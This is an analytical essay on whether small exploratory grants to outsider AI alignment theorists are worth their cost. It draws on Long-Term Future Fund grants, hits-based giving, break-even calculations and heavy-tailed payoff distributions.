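# The expected value of small exploratory grants to outsider alignment theorists

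## What are these grants, and who makes them?

AI alignment is the study of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Much of the work happens at AI companies, universities and specialist non-profits, but a few charitable funds also pay people outside these institutions. In March 2019 one such fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), gave $30,000 to Anand Srinivasan, formerly the chief technology officer of a software company, to work independently on a mathematical framework. The framework was meant to let researchers prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. For instance, a program that plays Go may be able to represent only Go positions, in which case it could not plan a takeover.

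EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the report on that round, gives the case for funding Srinivasan in a few lines. Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended the grant, had co-founded the software company with him. Zhu found the research direction promising and wrote that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, would judge the quality of the results. Zhu recommended $30,000 each for two more theorists on much the same grounds: Nikhil Kunapuli, who was looking for safety concepts in theoretical biology, and David Girardo, who drew on category theory and neuroscience.

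*Exploratory grants* like these are small and short, roughly $5,000 to $50,000, and a funder makes them to find out whether a person or an idea deserves more. *Alignment theory* is conceptual or mathematical work, rather than mainly experimental work, on how an AI system could be made to pursue intended goals. An *outsider* is a researcher with no post at an established alignment group and little or no record in the field, but an outsider may still know people in it. Srinivasan had run a company with the man who recommended him, and most outsiders who get these grants seem to have at least one friend or admirer in the field.

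A *long shot* is a proposal that its funder expects to fail. Zhu put no odds on Srinivasan's project, so we can't tell whether he considered it a long shot. The *funding bar* is the value per dollar of the last grant a funder would make before its money ran out. Any other grant has to beat that value, because money given to a theorist can't go to another applicant.

### Why the work is hard to judge

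An experimental project in AI safety usually ends in a measurement, such as how often a model trained in a new way misbehaves. A theorist delivers a definition or a proof, and a reader who has checked every line of the proof may still not know whether it matters. For example, Daniel Demski received $30,000 from the LTFF in November 2019. Habryka (2019), writing as one of the fund's managers, quotes his plan for a paper on the foundations of decision theory. Demski would start from an agent that has preferences over its actions in each possible world and apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which numbers called utilities can represent preferences. He would then combine the worlds and derive both the agent's utilities and its beliefs about which world it is in. He hoped to reach the usual result with one or more of the axioms removed. A competent mathematician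 could check the proof, but couldn't tell from it whether a weaker set of axioms brings anybody closer to a safe AI system.

Milestones are scarce for the same reason. After six months, a theorist may have a folder of drafts whether they are on to something or lost.

Few people are qualified to read the drafts, and the funders often aren't among them. In the April 2019 round, Oliver Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on "impact measures", equations meant to measure how much an agent changes its surroundings. Habryka admired the way Turner worked but thought impact measures were very unlikely to yield much progress on the core problems. In an explanation published by EA Funds, he wrote that he backed the grant anyway because he did not spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view, and other researchers he trusted were excited.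 Without them, he wrote, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of that size.

Those trusted readers came from a small circle. MIRI researchers were to assess the work of Srinivasan, Kunapuli and Girardo. Demski had attended MIRI's summer programme and had testimonials from people there. John Wentworth, whom the LTFF paid $30,000 in November 2019 to build a theory of abstraction, had also attended the programme. Habryka, though, said a main reason for that grant was how several leading researchers had responded to Wentworth's public posts. So for all five theorists the fund relied at least partly on the judgment of people around a single institute, and it shared any blind spots they had.

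### Hits-based giving

The usual argument for funding work that the funder can barely assess goes back to *Hits-based giving* (2016), an essay Holden Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Hits-based giving means choosing grants for the expected total value of the whole portfolio and accepting that most of them will fail. A *hit* is a grant whose result is valuable enough to make up for many failures.

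In the essay, Karnofsky compares two hypothetical $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He treats them as equally good, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. He adds that Open Philanthropy would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value were high enough, and that much of the best philanthropy probably fails.

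On the arithmetic alone, a funder should be indifferent between safe and risky grants of equal expected value. Karnofsky argues from history that risky grants often do better. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. He adds that philanthropists can back unproven ideas because they need neither profits nor votes, and that venture capital already depends on a few large successes.

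In a footnote to the essay, Karnofsky concedes that the historical cases may suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody remembers the failures. He replies that his examples do not come from a huge pool, because the philanthropists in them would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent donors in their fields before they made the gifts. That reply is fair for Rockefeller and McCormick, but it applies poorly to small grants for unknown theorists. The relevant pool for those grants is everyone who ever asked for a stipend to work on a theory, and nobody has compiled a list of them.

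People who cite the essay for its tolerance of failure tend to forget its conditions. Karnofsky wants the funder either to understand a field deeply or to have a high-trust relationship with someone who does. He wants few people making the decision, because committees rarely settle on the kind of unusual bet that becomes a hit. He also wants the funder to think through the best and worst plausible cases and to know what other funders in the field are doing. The last condition guards against *adverse selection*. A funder who backs exciting projects on a superficial understanding, and finds that nobody else is backing them, risks systematically favoring projects that others refused for good reasons. This risk clearly applies to outsiders' theories of alignment.

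Karnofsky also warns against arrogance. A hits-based funder will often look overconfident and underinformed, and he acknowledges a real risk that it will be both. He distinguishes such a funder from an arrogant one by whether it states its uncertainty, works hard to learn the case against its own ideas, and sticks to ordinary honesty in its dealings.

The 2019 grants partly meet these conditions. Karnofsky's ideal opportunity is one where a trusted, knowledgeable staff member is very excited about a person with an unusual approach that few others appreciate, and Zhu's recommendation of Srinivasan fits that description. Zhu's personal tie doesn't count against the grant by the essay's standards, because Karnofsky declines to put extreme weight on avoiding conflicts of interest as long as decision-makers hear about them, and Zhu disclosed his. The grants are weaker on depth of understanding.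 Habryka's note about Turner shows a funder relying on the second-best option, which is to trust somebody else's understanding.

Open Philanthropy's position has since changed. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which restates the 2016 essay, keeps the pair of million-dollar grants but adds that the organisation suspects its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. The organisation treats this uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer lower-risk work in some cases, even when a riskier option looks better on paper. It looks for people with strong track records, and reports that one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. It tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and makes no grant when it is unsure what success would look like.

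Read literally, those rules exclude most of the grants discussed here, because outsiders by definition have no track record and theoretical work is among the hardest research to evaluate. A funder of outsider theorists can therefore adopt the general logic of hits-based giving from its best-known advocate, but has to do without a track record, the predictor that advocate trusts most. One can reasonably answer that a small grant is a cheap way to create the missing record. But the funder is then buying information, which is valuable only if somebody can interpret it when the grant ends.

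### The funders

The LTFF was the main source of these grants for years. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. EA Funds reports that the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. The fund also supported work outside AI, and its 2019 grant lists include a biosecurity summit, a forecasting website and a fiction writer.

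The Long-Term Future Fund was busiest after 2021. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263 of them (30%), spending about $9.1 million, or an average of $34,600 per grant. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which uses a different counting method and period, reports 327 grants worth $12.16 million and an acceptance rate of 37.4%, or 50% excluding applications that the managers rejected at first sight.

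Larger funders mostly don't make grants this small. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, a late 2024 essay by one of the fund's managers, explains that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, so a person who needed $30,000 had few places to ask. The essay also estimates a typical stipend at about $100,000 a year. At that rate, $30,000 pays for less than four months of a theorist's time. Open Philanthropy did fund these people indirectly, since it had historically provided around 40% of the LTFF's money.

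The LTFF's practice also shows how a funding bar works. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund approved the application if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then rose to 2.5, and to 2.9 in 2023, because applications had improved in number and quality while donations had fallen. An application with an average of 2.3 would have succeeded in early 2022, but the same application would have failed a year later. The score is only a rough measure of value per dollar, because the managers mainly asked whether a grant cleared the threshold and, by their own account, scored clear cases less carefully.

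The Long-Term Future Fund published invented grants, blended from real applications, to show donors what fell near its funding threshold. One is an $85,000 grant for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it should reason. In the example, the fund had paid the applicant once before, without substantial results. This grant clears a bar of 2.0 but not 2.5. Another gives $55,000 to a highly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science to search alone for new ways in which advanced models fail. It clears the bar even if the fund has only $100,000 to spend in six months. Because the two examples differ in both subject and applicant, we can't tell which of these led the managers to rate the first one lower.

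The LTFF closed in August 2026, when its managers stepped back, and EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, run by a new full-time team. The new fund is much smaller for now. EA Funds puts its seed money at about $1 million, enough for about 29 grants of the LTFF's 2022–23 average size, and hopes to raise several times more. According to the fund's official page, *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Individuals may apply at any time. The launch announcement repeats the hits-based case almost word for word: most grants will return little, and an occasional large success will make up for them. However, it focuses mostly on founders, on the grounds that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and too few new organisations. Lone theorists are still eligible, but they aren't the kind of applicant the fund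 was set up to find.

The fund has no record yet to judge it by. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early October. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a donor guide to the fund, says the charity has not yet evaluated it.

ACX Grants works on a similar scale with a much simpler process. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs it for his readers' charitable and scientific projects, and Manifund, a non-profit funding platform, handles the administration. For the round that followed the 2022 and 2024 cohorts, Alexander announced $200,000 of his own money and an expected $800,000 from other donors. Most grants would be between $5,000 and $50,000, and the application form would take 15 to 30 minutes. The programme does not focus on alignment. Past grants have funded a drug against parasitic worms,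 a prediction-market platform and a laboratory working on artificial kidneys, among other projects. In the same announcement, Alexander said he planned to take a claim on future equity from some grantees, because a few earlier ones had become valuable companies. That brings his programme closer to venture capital than the LTFF ever was, since returns from a successful start-up can help fund later grants. Funders of alignment theory get no such return, even when the theory succeeds.

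Newer funding sources offer grants of the same size. The launch post *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round of rapid grants for AI safety, each between $5,000 and $50,000. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 individuals with their own budgets have made 331 grants on the platform, totaling $5.1 million.

None of these funders appears to publish how much of its funding goes to theory by outsiders. The most comprehensive database, Manifund's Trace, covers $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*, and can break funding down by cause area. But Manifund cautions that AI assigned most of the cause-area tags and that they may be inaccurate. Even accurate tags would not show whether a recipient was an outsider.

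A hand count of the LTFF's April and November 2019 rounds gives a rough estimate of the share that went to outsider theorists. Srinivasan, Kunapuli, Girardo, Wentworth and Demski received $150,000 of about $1.34 million, or 11%. With Turner, who already had some standing in the field, the share is 13%. If it had held over the fund's whole life, outsider theorists would have received $4 million to $5 million in nine years. That is a guess from two old rounds, and the true share may well be lower, because the fund's applicants changed. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* reports that by late 2024, more than two-thirds of a typical cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, were applying to the fund. It adds that the managers expected to make more grants to people with that kind of training. A hand count of the later rounds would also be incomplete. Zhang, Parikh and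 colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, note that 13 grantees, who received $529,819 between them, asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants.

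## How is the expected value of one such grant worked out?

Take a $30,000 grant like the one the LTFF made to Srinivasan. The funder pays costs that are nearly certain in return for a small chance of a large benefit, so it needs to know how small that chance can be before the grant stops making sense. The calculation has four terms:

Net value = p × V × u − K

The chance of a hit is p, and V is the value of the hit. The *counterfactual share*, u, is the part of that value that would not have come about without the grant. K is the *full cost*, meaning the grant plus reviewing, administration and expected harm to the funder, the grantee and the applicant pool. Setting the net value to zero gives the *break-even probability*, the chance of a hit at which expected benefit equals full cost:

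p* = K ÷ (V × u)

A funder who thinks the true chance is higher than p* should make the grant.

### The benefit side

A theorem about AI systems has no market price, so the funder measures V by comparison with other grants it could make. A hit has a V of $10 million if the funder would be indifferent between getting the result and having another $10 million to spend on grants that only just clear its funding bar. The costs in K are measured in the same unit. A grant with a net value of zero therefore does as much good as the last grant the funder would otherwise have made. A grant with a negative net value may still do some good, but less than the money could do elsewhere.

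V also depends on how much money the funder has. When a shortage of donations raises the bar, as it did at the LTFF, a dollar at the bar buys more, so the same theorem is worth fewer dollars. A surplus of money has the opposite effect. EA Funds quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If that money arrives faster than good projects do, the V of every possible hit will rise even if no one learns anything new about alignment.

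V should be the value of a hit minus the cost of the further grants needed to complete the work. A theorist who turns out to be brilliant will need a salary for years. If a hit is worth $10 million but requires $1 million in further grants, V is $9 million.

To set u, the funder has to guess what would have happened if it had refused the grant. Another funder might have paid, the theorist might have done the work in the evenings, or somebody else might have found the same result a year later. In 2023, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, seemed fairly unlikely to have funded the work instead. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, put the overlap between its higher-rated applicants and applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes at around 10%. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a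 New AI Fund*, the managers' farewell post of August 2026, the fund's lead wrote that other grantmakers now run high-volume programmes in technical AI safety and career changes. That suggests a lower u today, though a lone theorist may fit those programmes badly. Even if another funder with the same bar would have paid, the grant still has some value, because it frees that funder's $30,000 for something else.

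Counterfactual shares can also count the same hit twice. Suppose a theorist needs both a first grant and a second one from a different funder to produce a hit. Each funder can set u at 1, because there would be no hit without its grant, and claim the whole $10 million. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, describes Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among everyone who contributed, as an ideal that nobody can compute for work on existential risk. His rough substitute is to reduce the estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result needs, which gives each of the two funders a u of about 0.5.

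### The cost side

The full cost has six parts:

K = grant + (review cost per application ÷ acceptance rate) + administration + expected career cost + expected reputational cost + cost of extra applications

The second part divides by the acceptance rate because a funder also pays for reading the applications it rejects. If it accepts 5% of applications, it reads 20 for every grant it makes. At $300 of a reader's time per application, that comes to $6,000 per grant. An acceptance rate of 5% is a pessimistic assumption. Bergal and colleagues reported 37.4% for the LTFF, which would bring the figure down to about $800 per grant. But that rate covers all the fund's applicants, and a funder who invited theories of alignment from anyone might well accept a much smaller share.

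Administration covers contracts, payments and legal checks, and $2,000 seems a reasonable placeholder for it. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Oliver Habryka recently started, charges a 3% platform fee and a 2% evaluator fee, which together come to $1,500 on a $30,000 grant. But a flat percentage probably understates the cost of small, unusual grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's lead wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about, some of them to individuals rather than organisations, took a disproportionate amount of time and put the fund's parent charity at disproportionate risk.

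Each of the two "expected" costs is a chance multiplied by a loss. If a theorist has a 20% chance of returning to the job market with a gap that costs them $50,000, the expected career cost is $10,000. A 1% chance of an embarrassment that costs the funder $500,000 in lost trust and donations gives an expected reputational cost of $5,000. The last part covers people who apply only because they saw a long shot get money. Four more applications at $300 each cost $1,200. If the funder later includes those four when measuring its acceptance rate, it should drop this part to avoid counting them twice.

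### Two illustrative grants

The figures in this table illustrate how the calculation behaves and are not estimates of any real funder's costs. For both grants, V is set at $10 million and u at 0.5, so a hit brings the funder $5 million of benefit it would not otherwise have had.

| | $30,000 grant | $5,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Reviewing ($300 ÷ 5%) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
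| Administration | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected career cost | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| Expected reputational cost | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Extra applications | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| **Full cost, K** | **$54,200** | **$20,700** |
| Break-even probability | 1.08% | 0.41% |
| Break-even if only the grant counts | 0.60% | 0.10% |

The larger grant breaks even if its chance of a hit is about one in 92. A funder who counted only the $30,000 cheque would put the break-even chance at one in 167, and would approve some grants whose expected benefit is less than their full cost. For instance, a grant with a 0.8% chance of a hit has an expected benefit of $40,000, which covers the cheque but not the other $24,200 in costs.

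The $5,000 itself is only a quarter of the small grant's full cost. Career cost falls because a few weeks away from a job do less damage than a few months, but the funder still has to read the 20 applications, draw up the contract and answer for the result. Cutting the grant by five-sixths therefore cuts the full cost by only 62%. To be as cost-effective as the large grant, the small one needs at least 38% of the large one's chance of a hit. That is difficult to achieve with $5,000, which pays for less than three weeks at the LTFF's typical stipend. This may be one reason why the usual range at EA Funds' new fund starts at $10,000.

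So far the formula treats every miss as worthless, which is too harsh, because a theorist whose idea fails may learn enough to be useful elsewhere. The LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang, who writes as Linch, said that a decent share of junior researchers on other speculative topics, such as digital sentience, go on to important work in neighbouring areas. If the average miss is worth $10,000 to the funder, the break-even probability of the $30,000 grant falls from 1.08% to about 0.89%. A grant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hit would still not break even.

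V has a much larger effect:

| V | Break-even, $30,000 grant | Break-even, $5,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10.8% | 4.1% |
| $10 million | 1.08% | 0.41% |
| $100 million | 0.11% | 0.04% |

No single cost affects the result nearly as much as V does. If reviewing cost $3,000 per application instead of $300, including the extra applications, the larger grant would break even at a probability of 2.38%. If the expected reputational cost were ten times as high, it would break even at 1.98%. A proportional change in u affects the result as much as the same proportional change in V, but u can't exceed 1, so a funder who starts at 0.5 can at most halve the break-even probability by raising it. V has no such limit, and a funder whose estimate of V is off by a factor of ten will make the wrong decision far more often than one who leaves out legal costs.

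### Where a figure for V could come from

The LTFF's managers have given a few dollar figures for the value of a researcher, though not of a theory. In the 2023 question session, a reader asked how much extra money in 2028 would be worth as much to the field as one more full-time AI safety researcher starting immediately. Lauro Langosco's "wild guess" was a 90% interval of $500,000 to $10 million. Daniel Eth started from the cost of a marginal researcher, about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that in perpetuity is equivalent to a lump sum of $1 million today, or $1.6 million in 2028. He concluded that a researcher just good enough to keep funding is worth $1 million to $2 million, that a decent number of people are worth ten times as much, and that a hundred times as much would be rare but not unimaginable.

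Eth's answer suits exploratory grants because he expected most of the benefit of such funding to come from the chance of finding somebody surprisingly good, and little from the first project. If a hit means discovering a researcher in his tenfold group, it is worth $10 million to $20 million in 2028 money, or about $6 million to $12 million at the time he wrote. The illustrative V of $10 million falls inside that range.

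The figures are weaker than they look because Eth started from the cost of a researcher and assumed that the marginal researcher is worth that cost. His $1 million therefore reflects funders' spending, not a measured effect on AI systems. The factors of ten and a hundred are his impressions. He noted that his calculations would change if new billionaires arrived, or if money could buy research labour from AI systems by 2028.

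### Grants that do harm

The formula can account for embarrassment and a stalled career, but not for a project that makes the world worse. Austin Chen of Manifund and Jeff Kaufman argued about this in the comments on Linch's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), an essay on why the LTFF had turned some applicants down. Chen compared funding in this field to seed investment, where catching the one company that grows a thousandfold is what matters and 99 failures do little damage. Kaufman replied that a seed investor can lose only the money invested, while a charitable grant can do much more damage, for example by funding a combative and unconvincing advocate or someone who handles dangerous information carelessly.

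Chen accepted that the risk was real but doubted that it should be given much weight, and compared two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project scores +1000, four score −100 and the other 95 score 0. The total is +600, so funding freely is worthwhile. In the second, two projects score +1000, three score −1000 and the rest score 0, for a total of −1000. Chen wrote that careful filtering starts to matter a lot in the second case.

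Suppose a strict review removes three-quarters of the harmful projects but also half of the hits, because the best ideas often look odd at first. Applied to his numbers, this review lowers the expected value of the first set from +600 to +400 and raises that of the second from −1000 to +250. A funder who doesn't know which set of numbers applies therefore can't tell whether to be strict.

Harm enters the formula as an extra cost, q × H, where q is the chance of a harmful outcome and H is the size of the harm the grant causes. If the $30,000 grant has a 4% chance of doing $1 million of harm, the extra cost is $40,000 and the break-even probability rises from 1.08% to 1.88%. If it instead has a 3% chance of doing $10 million of harm, which equals the value of a hit, the extra cost is $300,000 and the break-even probability is 7.1%.

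Chen's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. For a lone theorist, that is probably right most of the time. The most likely exception is a theory that helps people build more powerful AI without making it safer. Linch describes an application, full of buzzwords and backed by several endorsements, that he and his colleagues could not distinguish from ordinary research on making models more capable. NunoSempere considers technical safety research relatively harmless but concedes that the safety community as a whole may have done damage by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the Long-Term Future Fund promises never to fund a project that its managers expect to do net harm, however much money they have. Because q and H are both guesses, that promise is hard to apply to a proposal nobody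 fully understands.

### Does a large enough V justify anything?

The break-even probability falls as V rises, so an enthusiast can justify any grant by raising V. Suppose an applicant claims that their theory would reduce existential risk by one percentage point. NunoSempere reports that Open Philanthropy once put the value of saving the world at $200 trillion, which makes the percentage point worth $2 trillion. At that V, the $30,000 grant breaks even at a chance of about one in 18 million. No reviewer can tell whether a theorist's chance of success is one in a million or one in a hundred million, so the funder would have to fund almost everyone who asked, including cranks.

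Philosophers call the extreme version of this *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to benefit trillions of beings. Even if the claim is 99.99999% likely to be false, the expected value of paying seems enormous. Open Philanthropy listed the case among its unsolved problems. It was comfortable with probabilities as a philosophical framework, but worried that introspecting to find one's own probability stops working in such cases, and also in ordinary guesses about when transformative AI will arrive. A funder who puts 1% on a stranger's theory of alignment is relying on the same kind of introspection.

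V is the amount the funder would have to spend on other grants to get the same result, so it doesn't necessarily run to trillions even if solving alignment is worth that much. If it is, every other grant with some chance of contributing is worth more too, and the funder's bar for making a grant rises. Suppose an ordinary $30,000 grant at the bar has a 0.1% chance of producing the same result. The funder could then buy the result for an average of $30 million, so V is $30 million whether the result is worth a billion dollars or a trillion.

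NunoSempere makes the same distinction with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and mental health, and he would pay that if he had to. But he can buy an excellent pair for less than $500, so he shouldn't pay more than that. He suspects that people have overvalued many projects meant to help the long-term future by confusing the two figures.

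He also estimates bounds on what a funder should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. For the lower bound, he divides all the money the existential-risk community has by all the risk, because spending everything to eliminate the risk would be a good trade. This gives about $5.4 million per basis point. For the upper bound, he imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from certainty to zero, which gives about $3 billion. At the lower price, V for the applicant's one percentage point is $540 million, and the grant breaks even at a one in 5,000 chance. At the upper price, V is $300 billion and the break-even chance is one in 2.8 million.

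These bounds rule out the most extreme claims but not ordinary exaggeration, and they are too far apart to settle a real decision. A closer comparison doesn't help much, because NunoSempere's estimate for technical AI safety research by promising students runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a range of nearly 700 to 1.

Comparison with the bar also fails if no ordinary grant, however large, could produce the outsider's result. Some enthusiasts for outsiders believe this is the case, because they think the established groups share a mistaken approach and only somebody from elsewhere will find the right one. If they are correct, the cost of an ordinary grant does not cap V. But the funder then has to judge whether the field is mistaken and whether this applicant has seen why, and keeping the grant small does not make either judgment easier.

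### Discounting claims without evidence

The other reply is to distrust the estimate itself. Karnofsky made this argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), which he wrote for the charity evaluator GiveWell five years before his essay on hits-based giving. He had met people who argued that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. In his example, most people would trust a restaurant's 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over another's three reviews averaging five, but a rule that picks the highest estimate would choose the second restaurant. Such a rule also gives applicants a strong reason to promise enormous benefits and keep the details vague.

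He proposes starting from a prior, meaning what one would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate, and moving toward the estimate only as far as its reliability warrants. Let the prior be a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of X arrives, so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives an adjusted expected value of

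X ÷ (X² + 1)

For large X this is just under 1/X, so larger estimates get smaller adjusted values. If a funder's prior for the net value of exploratory grants has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100,000, a rough estimate of $1 million (X = 10) shrinks to about $9,900, and one of $10 million (X = 100) to about $1,000.

This answers the mugger, but a hits-based funder can't use the same prior. It puts a $10 million success a hundred standard deviations from the mean, which amounts to assuming from the start that hits don't happen. The size of the discount depends heavily on how likely one thought extreme results were to begin with. GiveWell notes that the same method works for log-normal distributions, which allow much larger extremes, if one applies it to logarithms. Suppose the typical grant produces $10,000 of value, somebody claims $10 million for a new one, and the claim's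 error has the same spread as the prior on the log scale. The adjusted median is then the geometric mean of the two figures, about $316,000. If the claim rises to $1 billion, the adjusted median rises to $3.2 million. Exaggerating a claim therefore still raises the result, but a claim a hundred times as large raises it only tenfold. The adjusted average, which an expected-value calculation needs, is higher than the median in both cases.

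An applicant does better by making the claim more reliable. If an independent mathematician has checked a proof, or other researchers have taken up one of the applicant's earlier ideas, the estimate has a smaller margin of error and is discounted less. Outsiders rarely have either kind of evidence when they apply.

### How LTFF managers decided

The managers seldom wrote these calculations down. One of them guessed in 2023 that they made explicit back-of-the-envelope estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had done the calculation for whole classes of grants, including those to independent researchers, and then used rough rules for each application. In the 2023 session, Linch wrote that competent funders would have detailed estimates of their grants' value and check them carefully afterwards. He admitted that the funders he knew, including the LTFF, did not.

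More often, a manager compared a proposal directly with an imagined grant that only just met the bar for funding. If the proposal cost three times as much, the manager asked whether they would rather fund it or three of the imagined grants. This keeps the most useful part of the formula, the comparison, without needing a figure for V. Exaggerating the value of solving alignment doesn't favor the proposal, because it raises the estimated value of both options. But the manager still needs some idea of how often each kind of grant succeeds, and has far less experience with strangers' theories than with ordinary research stipends.

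## How heavy-tailed are the payoffs, and what follows from that?

The break-even formula gives every hit the same value, V, but hits differ in value. An average V of $10 million could mean that most hits are worth about $10 million, or that one hit in a hundred is worth $1 billion and the rest are worth almost nothing. In the second case the payoffs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme outcomes supply much of the total.

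### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which Vilfredo Pareto used to describe how unevenly people hold wealth. If m is the smallest possible outcome, the proportion of outcomes larger than x is

(m ÷ x)^α

The exponent α, or *tail index*, determines how quickly payoffs become rarer as they get larger. At α = 2, payoffs above $10 million are a hundred times rarer than payoffs above $1 million. At α = 1 they are only ten times rarer, so payoffs between $10 million and $100 million add as much to the total as those between $1 million and $10 million.

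By the same formula, the top fraction p of outcomes are those larger than m × p^(−1/α). Adding them up and dividing by the total gives the share they supply:

p^(1 − 1/α)

Newman derives this result in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, but his exponent is α + 1 because he describes the density of outcomes at x instead of the proportion above x. At α = 1.16, which gives the 80/20 rule, the top 1% of outcomes supply 0.01^(1 − 1/1.16), or about 53% of the total. At α = 2, they supply 10%.

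The share formula works only when α is above 1. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite, because each tenfold range of payoff sizes adds at least as much to the total as the range below it. Any real set of grants still has a finite average, but Newman points out that this average is a poor predictor of the next set's, because a sample occasionally contains one value far larger than the rest.

Even a finite mean can depend on outcomes that nobody has seen. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) models early-stage investments with an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the money invested. In Newman's convention that is a tail index of 1.05, and the average investment returns 7.4 times its cost. (If 2.05 were the tail index itself, the average investment would lose about a third of its money.) The paper also warns that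 real returns have a ceiling, and puts the largest of the past two decades at between 50 and 1,000 times the investment. The model's average falls to 2.4 with a ceiling of 1,000, and to 1.6 with a ceiling of 50. So two-thirds of the original average came from returns above 1,000 times the investment. A funder of alignment theory knows even less about where the ceiling on its returns is.

### Patents, start-ups and citations

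Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compiled eight datasets on what inventions and young companies earned. For two of them, they surveyed and interviewed the holders of German patents filed in 1977 and kept in force until 1995. One of these sets covers patents of German origin and the other covers patents of US origin. The remaining six cover university royalties, the gains and losses of venture capital firms, share prices after companies went public, and estimated profits on new drugs.

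| Data set | Observations | Value in the top 10% | Tail index of the largest outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents of German origin | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patents of US origin | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' patent licences, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
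| Technology companies after listing | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Scherer and colleagues calculated that $1,000 invested in each of the 110 listed companies would have grown to a total of $534,580 by the end of 1995. The same money in the NASDAQ index would have grown to $501,908. Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen together accounted for $207,675 of the portfolio's value, and an investor who missed any one of the three would have done worse than the index. The researchers' first search had missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have become $129,958 and added almost a quarter to the portfolio's value.

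Only the drugs have a tail index above 1. The other figures imply infinite means, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, Scherer and colleagues fitted the index by drawing a least-squares line through the data on logarithmic scales, a method that Newman says gives biased exponents. Second, they found that the full range is usually fitted better by a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve and the mean is always finite. Scherer had already come to that view about the fit in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (1996), based on royalties, drugs and start-ups.

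Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the distribution looks lognormal overall but argue that its tail is fatter than a lognormal's. Using statistical methods for extreme values, they estimate a tail index of about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, so the mean may not exist.

This dispute matters less to a funder than it seems to. A lognormal distribution in which the top tenth hold 88% of the value, as in the German sample, gives the top 1% about 55%, almost the same share as a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16. The lognormal's mean is about 20 times its median, so the typical result is a poor estimate of the average. The exact shares should be treated with some caution under either distribution. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that quantities calculated from an assumed law may fit the data less well than the law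 itself does. For example, a Pareto distribution with α = 1.22 gives the top tenth of the 1970s drugs 66% of the value, but their measured share was 55%.

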